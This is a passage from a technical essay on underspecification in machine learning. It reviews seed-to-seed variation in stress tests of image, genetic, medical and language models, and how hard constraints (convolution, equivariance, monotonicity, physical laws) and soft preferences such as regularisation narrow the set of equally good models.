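For their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted copies of those images. They repeated the experiment with BiT, a larger network already trained on some 300 million images. They fine-tuned it 30 times, each time continuing its training on ImageNet from the same starting network.

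| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

All the corruptions here are at their highest intensity. On pixelated images, a ResNet-50 one standard deviation above the average is 4.8 points more accurate than one that is one standard deviation below, although the two score almost the same in ordinary validation. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on any of the corruptions. Variation between models increased less on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

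BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but its accuracy still varied between runs, and on images with altered contrast it varied more than ResNet-50's. All 30 BiT runs started from the same pretrained network, so these figures don't include any variation from pretraining, which was much longer.

Chance will always cause some variation between runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured this variation by training a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. He then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their high scores had mostly come from luck with the particular test images.

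Jordan found that these networks' errors on different images were nearly independent, so a network that got one image wrong was about as likely as the average run to get another wrong. He estimated that the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the distribution the test set was drawn from, was a twentieth of the variance in test scores. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 points for true accuracy, compared with 0.15 for test scores.

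His finding strengthens the case that retrained networks are equally good on the training distribution, and it also gives a limit against which to compare variation in stress tests. If errors are independent and average accuracy is p on n images, the standard deviation between runs can be at most √(p(1 − p)/n). ImageNet-C has 50,000 images per corruption at each intensity, so for ResNet-50 on pixelated images the limit is 0.18 points. The observed 2.4 points is about 13 times as large, far too much to result from independent errors. On images with altered brightness, the limit is 0.22 points and the observed figure is 0.3, so the evidence of real differences is much weaker. Jordan names distribution shift as an exception to his result, because repeated runs do differ substantially in true accuracy when the test distribution differs from the training one.

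Averaging the predictions of differing models may not solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues averaged the predictions of the ResNet-50 networks. This improved accuracy on ordinary images, but on pixelated images even the average of all 50 did not beat the best single network, which a developer can identify only with labelled pixelated images.

### Genetic risk scores

A polygenic risk score is a linear model that predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Some pairs of variants occur together so often that either one predicts the trait equally well in the population that supplied the data, even if only one affects the trait. These pairs are like x₁ and x₂ in the linear example, except that they don't match perfectly.

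D'Amour and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build genetic scores for the fluid pressure inside the eye. They found 4,054 genetic variants associated with this pressure and sorted them into 129 clusters of closely correlated variants. They then fitted 1,000 models, each using one variant from every cluster, to data from the same 82,309 British participants. For one model, the variants were selected with a standard genetics program. For the other 999, they were picked at random.

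The models performed almost equally well on 9,662 other British participants. Their performance varied far more on 14,898 "non-British" participants, a group the researchers defined by genetic distance from the British one. The rank correlation between the models' errors in the two groups was only 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.20. The standard program's choice slightly outperformed the random ones in the British group but not in the other.

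A low correlation is partly expected when validation errors are this close, because small chance differences then affect the models' ranking. But a developer choosing among these models has the same problem, and to choose well she would need data from the other population or biological evidence about which variants affect eye pressure.

### Retinal and skin images

Medical stress tests are often much smaller, which makes chance harder to rule out. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, varying only the random initial weights used for fine-tuning. They tested the networks on images from a camera type absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random diseased eye higher than a random healthy one.

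AUC varied more between networks on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Some increase would occur by chance, because the new camera had only 287 images and the ordinary set had 3,712. D'Amour and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty in each standard deviation and found that chance would not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). Calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the disease occurs, also differed. Two of the networks had nearly the same calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers everyone above a fixed predicted risk could therefore refer quite different numbers of patients depending on which network it received.

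The evidence from skin images is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of ten networks that classified skin conditions across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between networks on some skin types than on the full test set, but those groups were also smaller, which could itself increase the variation. To measure how much variation group size alone can produce, they used a permutation test. They repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels among the images, which created random groups of the same sizes, and recalculated how much accuracy varied between networks.

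| Skin type | Images | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only skin type IV showed more variation than random groups usually do. This is modest evidence, because four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower even if no real differences exist. D'Amour and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory. With only 109 images of type V, the test could easily have missed a real difference, so its high p-value doesn't show that the networks perform alike on that skin type.

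### Gender associations in BERT

BERT is a language model from 2018 that learns first from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from labelled examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times for each task, which gave them 100 predictors per task.

One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The predictors' scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. In a contrastive test, the researchers used the predictors to compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for many other professions. A predictor with no gender association would give both pairs the same score on average. The researchers then correlated the difference in scores with the share of women in each profession in the United States. This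 correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds.

The second task was to identify which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. The rank correlation between accuracy and gender association was 0.21 in the first task and 0.08 in the second. High accuracy therefore did not require a strong gender association, and a developer could choose a predictor with a weak one while losing little or no accuracy.

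The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed, especially for pronouns, where predictors from the same pretrained model tended to have similar gender associations. Most developers download a single pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning, so they would not see the variation that comes from pretraining. A published stress-test result from one pretrained model also may not hold for another with the same design and training data.

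Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass others. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the five models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but it varied more on most of the stress tests, which included misspellings, irrelevant phrases and misleading word overlap. Scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated. Not every behaviour varies with the seed, however. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports that language models' grammatical preferences were mostly stable across three seeds.

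### Lucky seeds

Developers sometimes rerun training and keep the best model, which helps only if that model's advantage is real. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, examined whether such advantages are real for certified robustness. A network's certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a program called a verifier can prove that no small change to the input, up to a fixed size, alters the network's answer.

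Le and Cao trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao also used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image up to a given size will alter the network's classification. At one such size, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, but the success rate had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The verifier was limited to five minutes per image, so its success rate depends on how easy a network is to verify as well as how robust it is.

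Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the networks' scores on them, to test whether a seed that does well on one half also does well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was between 0.966 and 0.989, depending on the size of the change. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, it was between 0.311 and 0.834. Le and Cao conclude that developers can't count on a seed's advantage carrying over to new test data.

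Both halves came from the same collection, so the experiment shows whether differences between networks are real, but not whether they survive a shift. The MNIST differences are clearly real. By Jordan's yardstick, independent outcomes on 100 images would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, far below the 28.9 observed. Where the Mars correlation was lowest, the standard deviation was 5.9 points and the limit was 4.9, so chance could explain most of the variation. That low correlation may reflect the small number of test images more than the networks. MNIST is the better evidence of underspecification because networks with almost equal accuracy had large, repeatable differences in certified robustness.

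Variation between seeds also makes it harder to show that one training method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds this variation to a statistical model for comparing medical-imaging methods. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, the difference between two models, one from each method, has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, even with an unlimited test set. In the paper's model, a 1-point lead then leaves about a 24% chance that the other method is better on average. In its simulations, the lead had to exceed 3 points to give confidence that the leading method was better.

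These figures may be too pessimistic. Sanchez and colleagues based the 1-point figure on studies with 16 to 188 test cases. Jordan's evidence suggests that much of the variation in such small studies could be sampling noise, which the statistical model already includes separately. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, but think it may remain substantial within subgroups of patients.

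### Why retraining gives a lower bound

After allowing for sampling noise, an experimenter can treat the gap between her best and worst retrained models as a lower bound on the spread in deployment performance, because some predictor she didn't sample may do better or worse than any she did. Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If one run in twenty produces a model that fails in deployment, ten runs will produce no such model about 60% of the time, and fifty runs about 8%.

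More test examples can't make up for too few training runs. Ten models tested on 3,000 images are still ten draws from the pipeline, however precisely the experimenter measures each one. For this reason, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of language models, uses the training run, not the prompt, as its unit of analysis.

Changing only the seed also leaves other arbitrary choices fixed, such as how initial weights are set, the learning rate, the number of examples per training step and the format of the data. Each of these can favour some solutions over others. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that varying them in combination would uncover a far larger set of equally good predictors. They describe their protocol as a way to detect underspecification rather than measure its full extent.

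### Alternative predictors without retraining

Training a large network fifty times often takes too much compute. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) introduced a method that needs less, because it makes alternative predictors from a single trained network. The method randomly changes the weights in one layer, then adjusts the next layer's weights so that the next layer's output stays as close as possible to the original on a sample of training inputs. The adjustment uses least squares, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights, and needs no labels. Different random changes produce different networks, which agree closely on familiar inputs but may disagree elsewhere.

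A two-layer version of the linear example shows the effect. The first layer passes on x₁ and x₂ unchanged, and the second gives each a weight of ½. A random change to the first layer then multiplies x₁ by 1.2. On training inputs, where x₂ = x₁, the output rises from x₁ to 1.1x₁. The smallest adjustment to the second layer that restores the original output changes its weights to about 0.451 and 0.459. The overall weights on x₁ and x₂ are then 0.541 and 0.459. They still add up to 1, so this is another model with zero validation error. But in deployment, where x₂ = −x₁, it predicts about 0.08x₁, while the original predicts 0.

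For the general case, Quint derives an exact formula. Let Δ(x) be the change that the random disturbance makes to the first layer's output for an input x. After the correction, the change in the next layer's output is

Θ(Δ(x) − Σ αᵢΔ(xᵢ)),

where Θ contains the next layer's original weights, the xᵢ are the sample inputs, and the αᵢ are coefficients from the least-squares fit. The correction works at x to the extent that the disturbance there is a combination of its effects on the sample. Whatever it can't reconstruct remains and can make the networks disagree.

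Quint applied the method to an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Averaging the predictions of the altered networks gave 80.8% accuracy on familiar images, compared with 81.1% for the original. On CIFAR-10, training one network took 8,010 seconds, and making the alternatives added at most about 100 seconds. Training 50 networks separately would have taken roughly 400,000 seconds, or more than four and a half days. Running the finished networks takes about the same amount of computation in either case.

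The CIFAR-10 experiments also tested whether the averaged predictions were less certain for images from other collections. When those collections were similar to CIFAR-10, a random unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.1% for five separately trained networks. This is good evidence that the method exposes useful disagreement, but it doesn't show that the altered networks cover the same range of deployment errors as retrained ones. Each altered network shares most of its weights with the original, so they too sample only part of the near-optimal set.

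Networks' predictions also sometimes fail to differ when they should. Quint took networks trained on skilled movements to predict how simulated robots move, and tested them on random movements. For three of the robots, a random, unfamiliar movement received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one at least 98% of the time. For a humanoid robot, the figure was 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who took agreement among the humanoid's networks as a sign of safety would usually have trusted them more on unfamiliar movements than on familiar ones.

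## Hard constraints built into the model

A hard constraint built into the model reduces underspecification by removing solutions from the near-optimal set, including rare ones that might never appear among fifty retrained models. Retraining can show how underspecified a pipeline is, but it doesn't reduce the underspecification. Solutions that satisfy the constraint may still differ a great deal, because each constraint fixes only one aspect of behaviour.

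### Convolution

Convolution is the most familiar hard constraint in image models. Suppose a layer turns an image of 100 by 100 pixels into another array of the same size. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions, or 100 million weights. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch around the same position, say three by three pixels, which sets all but 90,000 of those weights to zero. It also uses the same nine weights for every patch, so only nine are free.

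Because the weights are the same everywhere, moving a pattern in the input moves the layer's response by the same amount. A layer that has learned to detect a mole's border in the middle of a photograph will also detect it near a corner, even if no training photograph had a mole there. The guarantee fails at the very edge of the image. In networks that skip positions between layers, it holds only for shifts that match the skipped steps.

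Convolution doesn't determine which patterns a network detects. A convolutional network can find violet ink anywhere in a photograph as easily as a border. The 50 ResNet-50 networks whose accuracy varied so much on pixelated images were all convolutional.

### Equivariance to a symmetry group

Convolution is one case of a more general constraint. A symmetry group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all rotations of a scene. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, call a network f equivariant to a group G if

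f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in G and every input x. Rotating the input and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then rotating the output. Where the output should not change at all, as with the diagnosis of a rotated mole, the condition becomes f(g·x) = f(x), which is called invariance.

Suppose springs hold a peg at the centre of a table, and a linear model predicts the force on the peg from its displacement. Both are vectors with two components, so the model has four weights. In the training data, somebody pulled the peg only east or west, and a pull of 1 cm east always gave a force of 2 newtons to the west. These data determine two of the four weights. The other two are free, so models that fit the data perfectly can predict any force for a pull to the north.

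If the model must be equivariant to rotations and reflections, the only linear models left are those that multiply the displacement by a single number, and the data fix that number at −2. For a pull of 1 cm north, every remaining model predicts 2 newtons to the south. In a nonlinear equivariant model, however, the force can depend on distance in any way, so measurements at 1 cm don't determine its predictions for longer pulls, such as 3 cm.

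If the true relation f* has the same symmetry, then

f(g·x) − f*(g·x) = g·(f(x) − f*(x)).

Rotations and reflections don't change lengths, so the model's error is the same size on a rotated input as on the original. If deployment inputs are just rotated versions of the training inputs, the deployment error D(h) equals the validation error V(h) for every predictor in the class, so validation predicts deployment however many predictors remain.

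### Monotonic relations and physical equations

A monotonic constraint requires the prediction never to rise, or never to fall, as one input increases and the others stay fixed. Suppose a model must never predict better survival for a more advanced tumour. If it gives a patient an 80% chance of survival at stage 2 and 60% at stage 4, it must give the same patient between 60% and 80% at stage 3, even if no training patient had that stage. At stage 5, the constraint only limits the prediction to at most 60%. It doesn't determine how steeply the risk rises with stage or how the prediction changes with unconstrained inputs.

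Physical laws can also restrict a model's possible outputs. Brehmer and colleagues trained networks to predict how solid objects move and collide. Their networks produce one shift and one rotation for each object and apply both to all its points. A predicted object therefore can't bend or stretch, although it can still end up in the wrong place.

Conservation of energy constrains models of molecules in a similar way. Such a model can predict a molecule's energy e and calculate the force on each atom as −∂e/∂x, where x is the atom's position. A molecule that returns to its starting shape then has its original energy, so no path through different shapes can create energy. The predicted energies may still be wrong. Predicting the forces directly scales much better, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) note in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, but it doesn't guarantee that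 energy is conserved.

Validation can be less informative when a model does not conserve energy. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) report that models with lower error on held-out molecular data do not always predict physical properties better. They propose testing whether a model conserves energy in practice during a simulation. Among models that passed, test error correlated more closely with performance on physical properties. This is probably because held-out error is measured on one configuration of atoms at a time, while small violations of energy conservation accumulate over many steps of a simulation.

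### Survival after prostate cancer

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) examines how the effect of a constraint changes as the amount of data grows. The data were records of 85,432 American patients who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiation therapy. The task was to predict from 23 features whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the patients were.

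The constraints came from a survey. Five clinicians stated, feature by feature, whether an increase would always raise or always lower the chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. The researchers kept the features on which a majority agreed and discussed them with a clinical colleague. Nine remained, all expected to lower survival:

- age at diagnosis and a score for other illnesses
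- four measures of the cancer's stage (the original tumour, the lymph nodes, distant spread and the overall stage group)
- the highest level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker, before treatment
- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look

Vallon and colleagues used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and can enforce monotonic relations during training. They set aside 17,087 patients for testing and drew training sets of 18 sizes from the rest, from 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples at each size. They trained two models on each sample, one with the nine constraints and one without. They used small training sets as a stand-in for severe underspecification, because less data rules out fewer models. They stopped at 8,000 because larger samples from the same pool would have overlapped too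 much.

The constrained models were more accurate only with 100 or 200 training patients. With more patients, the two kinds of model performed equally well in both AUC and average precision, which summarises the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. When Vallon and colleagues trained one model of each kind on all 68,345 available patients, both had an AUC of 0.77.

The models' behaviour did not converge in the same way. Vallon and colleagues measured the average difference between the two models' predicted probabilities and how often the models disagreed about which of two patients, one who survived and one who died, had the better chance of survival. They also compared SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each feature. All three differences shrank as the training sets grew, then levelled off above zero. Even with 68,345 patients, the unconstrained model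 sometimes predicted that survival would improve as tumour stage, PSA or the secondary Gleason pattern increased, both where data were sparse and where they were plentiful.

With more data, therefore, the constraint no longer improved accuracy, but it still affected behaviour. The near-optimal set included both models that follow the clinicians' expectations and models that break them, and validation did not distinguish between them. Only the constraint excluded the models that break them. It still left some behaviour undetermined. For example, the tumour's stage was missing for 30% of patients, and an ordering of stages does not determine where a patient with no recorded stage belongs.

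The study doesn't show that the constrained models would do better in deployment, because the test patients came from the same database and the same two years. Clinicians didn't generally prefer the constrained models either. Six clinicians compared pairs of predictions for 216 patients, using charts of each model's five most important features. The models came from training sets of 400, a size at which the constrained and unconstrained models had similar accuracy. The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with guessing. They chose it more often when the two explanations differed more (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues take this as a first sign that clinicians can recognise the better-aligned model when the difference is large enough. But the charts may be a poor way to show a monotonic relation, since each one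 covers a single patient.

### Voltages on unseen electricity grids

Developers can test a model for electricity networks directly on unfamiliar inputs by leaving a whole grid out of training. In *Physics-Informed Inductive Biases for Voltage Prediction in Distribution Grids*, Okoyomon, Yaniv and Goebel (2025) trained networks to predict the voltage at every connection point of a local grid from the loads and the properties of the lines. Physical equations determine these voltages, but solving them is slow and sometimes fails. The baseline was a graph neural network, which passes information between connection points along the lines that join them and applies one set of rules to grids of any size and layout.

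Okoyomon and colleagues added one bias at a time. One version used complex numbers throughout. A voltage in an alternating-current grid has a magnitude and a phase angle, which engineers combine into a single complex number. Multiplying that number by a complex weight can only scale and rotate it. This takes two free weights where an ordinary layer has four, so it is a hard constraint on each layer. Another version predicted deviations from a known reference voltage. For the third version, they briefly continued training the baseline with a penalty for violating the power-flow equations, which is a soft preference. None of the three versions forces the predicted voltages to obey those equations.

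The data were 3,000 networks derived from ten base grids. In the ordinary test, the training and test data both included networks from all ten grids. In the harder test, Okoyomon and colleagues trained on nine grids and tested on the tenth, holding out each grid in turn. The table gives the root-mean-square error in voltage magnitude as a percentage of the grid's nominal voltage.

| Model | Familiar grids | Average over unseen grids | Worst unseen grid |
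|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.67% | 1.79% | 2.87% |
| Physics penalty | 0.64% | 1.66% | 2.66% |
| Deviation from reference | 0.66% | 1.83% | 3.89% |
| Complex numbers | 0.56% | 1.89% | 5.84% |

The complex-valued model had the lowest error on familiar grids but the highest average error on unseen ones. The reversal comes from a single rural low-voltage grid, where its error was 5.84%, against 0.87% for the baseline. Over the other nine unseen grids, its error averaged 1.45%, against 1.90% for the baseline. The physics penalty improved modestly on the baseline in seven of the ten unseen grids. Okoyomon and colleagues report only one result for each model on each grid, so some of the smaller differences could be due to the random seed.

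They claim that complex numbers reduced the error in phase angle by about two orders of magnitude. On familiar grids, the reported error fell from 0.157 to 0.0024 degrees, a factor of 66, but the average percentage error in the same angles fell by only 16%. A mix-up of units would explain the discrepancy, since one radian is about 57.3 degrees. If the complex-valued model's errors are really in radians, they come to about 0.14 degrees on familiar grids and 1.2 on unseen ones, compared with 0.16 and 1.3 for the baseline. The published figures don't establish which unit was used, so until somebody checks, the claim is weak evidence for the constraint.

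### Whether constraints still pay at large scale

Many researchers expect built-in constraints to matter less as data and computing power grow, since a large model can learn a symmetry from examples. This expectation applies the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Others argue that a constrained model starts with fewer candidate functions and can use all its data and computation to choose among them.

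Brehmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on their colliding objects by training a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in position. At every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant network's error was about half that of the standard one. The fitted curves for the lowest error at a budget of C operations are 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard network and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one. On these curves the advantage shrinks from a factor of about 2.3 to 1.8 over the range, but the exponents are uncertain enough that it may not shrink at all.

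The equivariant network's advantage with limited data was easier to match. Brehmer and colleagues trained the standard network for thousands of passes over a small dataset, applying a new random symmetry transformation to each example on every pass, and it did as well as the equivariant one. They also warn that comparing networks by operation count favours equivariant ones, which tend to use hardware less efficiently. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The largest amount of compute they used was a millionth of what the biggest language models of the time required.

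Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found an advantage that grows with scale. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular samples to predict energies and forces, and fitted the error to a curve proportional to 1/C^γ, where C is the amount of computation. A larger γ means that the error falls faster as computation increases.

| Network | γ | Reduction in error from ten times the computation |
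|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| Equivariant, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| Equivariant, using higher-order geometric features | 0.403 | 60% |

The ordering was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. Training the unconstrained network with an added penalty for breaking the symmetry left γ unchanged, although they tried only one such penalty.

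They interpret these results as evidence for building in symmetry, but symmetry alone cannot account for them. All three equivariant networks have rotational symmetry built in, yet γ differs far more among them than between the simplest of them and the unconstrained network. Much of the benefit seems to come from how well a network can represent geometry within the constraint. The designs also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms each step of the calculation combines.

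AlphaFold 3, introduced by Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, is the best-known case of a model that dropped built-in constraints. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, described proteins with a reference frame for each amino acid and angles for its side chain. AlphaFold 3 instead starts from random atomic coordinates and refines them step by step. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that this removed the need for terms that enforce correct stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, and allowed the model to handle many more kinds of molecule. According to *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology*, the new design discarded almost everything credited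 for AlphaFold 2's success. Brehmer and colleagues add that its developers had found no benefit in equivariant designs and trained on transformed examples instead.

The change also left some behaviour unspecified. Most amino acids exist in two mirror-image forms, L and D, and natural proteins consist almost entirely of the L form. *HighRes_Builder*, a paper on modelling unusual amino acids, reports that AlphaFold 3 consistently predicts D-amino acids as L-amino acids, even when the input specifies the right form. Overall, AlphaFold 3 got the form right about 64% of the time. A constraint that assumed the L form everywhere would make the same mistake. The model lacks a rule that preserves whichever form the input specifies.

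In language models, the dispute is more about whether one design suits every kind of text than about symmetry. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small transformers on seven datasets of ordinary text, program code and mathematics questions. They varied the activation functions, the normally fixed curves through which a network passes its intermediate values. In a warm-up phase, they let these curves adapt to one dataset, then froze the curves and used them in new models trained from scratch on the same dataset or another. Only 128 numbers carried over from the warm-up.

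Curves adapted to the target dataset improved results on all seven datasets. Curves from ordinary text also worked well for code, and did about as well as the standard curves for mathematics, but curves from mathematics did worse than the standard ones on text and code. The gain was larger for narrower tasks. Adapted curves raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points in models trained on all 56 types of mathematics question, and by 3.5 to 7.5 points in models trained on a single type. When the researchers scrambled the order of words and symbols during the warm-up, the resulting curves worked very poorly, so the benefit doesn't come from word frequencies alone.

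These curves are a built-in bias but not a hard constraint, because a large enough standard network could represent the same functions. The results therefore concern what a model learns easily rather than what it can learn. The models had only 40 to 120 million parameters, and Teney, Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the gains persist in much larger ones.

The time each check takes may matter as much as the size of the model. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) point out in *The FIL Hypothesis* that a million one-hour checks, run one after another, would take 114 years. If a proposed solution works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With 100 attempts, that is about 10% for p = 0.001 and 63% for p = 0.01, so restricting the search to better candidates helps most when attempts are few. Rozanov and colleagues report better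 results from such restrictions in writing code for graphics processors, where a check takes minutes.

The scaling studies mostly measure error on data like the training data, so they show how efficiently a network learns but not which properties it is guaranteed to keep on other data. A network that has learned rotational symmetry from rotated examples may lose it on unfamiliar molecules, while an equivariant network keeps it on any input. A developer who needs that guarantee would still have a reason to build in the symmetry even if scale eventually closed the gap in accuracy.

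### When the constraint is wrong

The guarantee is useful only if the constraint is true. Suppose the springs around the peg are stiffer along the north–south axis, so that a 1 cm pull produces a force of 3 newtons to the north or south but 2 newtons to the east or west. If the training data contain equal numbers of pulls in all four directions, the best equivariant linear model multiplies by −2.5 and is off by half a newton on every pull, however much data it has. Validation reveals the problem, because an unconstrained model fits the same data perfectly. If the data contain only pulls to the east and west, the constrained model gets a perfect validation score but is wrong by 1 newton on pulls to the north.

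For a symmetry that holds only approximately, the error on a rotated input g·x is at most

|f(x) − f*(x)| + |g·f*(x) − f*(g·x)|.

The first term is the model's error on the original input. The second is the amount by which the true relation breaks the symmetry, here 1 newton. A nearly correct symmetry therefore does little harm, but better training cannot reduce the second term, because it doesn't depend on the model.

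Sometimes the developer can make the constraint valid by adding an input. Gravity breaks rotational symmetry, since a scene turned on its side doesn't develop like an upright one. Brehmer and colleagues restored the symmetry by giving the network the direction of gravity as an input and rotating that direction along with the objects.

Comparing constrained and unconstrained models on training sets of increasing size can expose a constraint that conflicts with the data. An approximately correct constraint may help when data are scarce but reduce performance once there are enough data to learn the true relation. Vallon and colleagues saw no such reversal with up to 8,000 patients. When they forced the nine features to raise predicted survival instead of lowering it, performance fell at every training-set size. Many models could therefore meet the clinicians' expectations without performing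 worse, but this was not true of arbitrary constraints.

A developer needs labelled data from unfamiliar conditions to detect a conflict that arises only outside the training distribution, such as the held-out grids that exposed the complex-valued model's failure. A contrastive test on the model alone can't replace this data. An equivariant model always passes such a test, because its prediction rotates with the input whether or not the true answer does. To find the true answer in the peg example, the developer has to pull the peg north and measure the force.

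## Soft preferences: simplicity, regularisation and the optimiser

Training can override a soft preference that the data contradict, but it cannot override a hard constraint, as the peg with uneven springs showed. Even a soft preference can be overridden only where there are data. Elsewhere, a strong preference determines the model's behaviour almost as completely as a constraint would, and a wrong preference does as much harm as a wrong constraint.

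### A flexible model that prefers simple curves

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that developers do not need to restrict what a model can represent. He recommends combining a very flexible model with a preference for simple solutions among those that fit the data. Real data may have structure that nobody expected, and a model that cannot represent that structure cannot learn it.

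His main example is a polynomial of high order J,

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J,

trained to minimise the sum of its misfit to the data and the penalty

Σ γ^j w_j², with γ > 1.

Adding a penalty like this is a form of regularisation. The factor γ^j grows with j, so a coefficient of a given size is penalised more on a higher power of x, and training uses the higher powers only if they improve the fit by more than the penalty they add. Wilson compared a quadratic, an ordinary order-15 polynomial and a penalised order-15 polynomial on three problems, with training sets of various sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every size.

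A small example shows how the penalty affects an underspecified problem. Suppose the training inputs are only −1, 0 and 1, and the output always equals the input. Then y = x and y = x³ both fit perfectly, as does any cubic with w₀ = w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₃ = 1. Among these cubics, the penalty γw₁² + γ³w₃² is lowest when w₃ = 1/(1 + γ²). The prediction at x = 2 is then 2 + 6w₃.

| γ | w₁ | w₃ | Error on training inputs | Prediction at x = 2 |
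|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all powers cost the same) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.06 |

A large γ brings the prediction at x = 2 close to 2, which is right if the true relation is the line but makes the prediction worse if it is x³, because the right answer is then 8. One measurement at x = 2 would distinguish the two. If it came out as 8, x³ would be the only cubic through all four points, and training with a weak enough penalty would find it whatever the value of γ, whereas a model restricted to straight lines could not. Without that measurement, γ alone determines the prediction. More validation data at −1, 0 and 1 wouldn't help the developer choose γ, because all three rows of the table would still have no error.

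A soft preference can also make a pipeline look better specified than it is, as starting every run at zero did in the linear example. If the preference makes some solutions common across seeds and others rare but still possible, ten retrained models may agree closely even though the near-optimal set, and therefore the deployment spread, is as wide as before.

### Preferring a symmetry without enforcing it

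Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, introduced a way to turn a built-in symmetry into a preference. Each layer of their network computes A(x) + B(x), where A must respect the symmetry and B is unrestricted. Training adds the penalty

‖A‖²/2σ_a² + ‖B‖²/2σ_b²,

where ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² are the sums of the squared weights in each part. If σ_b is much smaller than σ_a, weights in B are expensive, so training uses B only for what A cannot explain.

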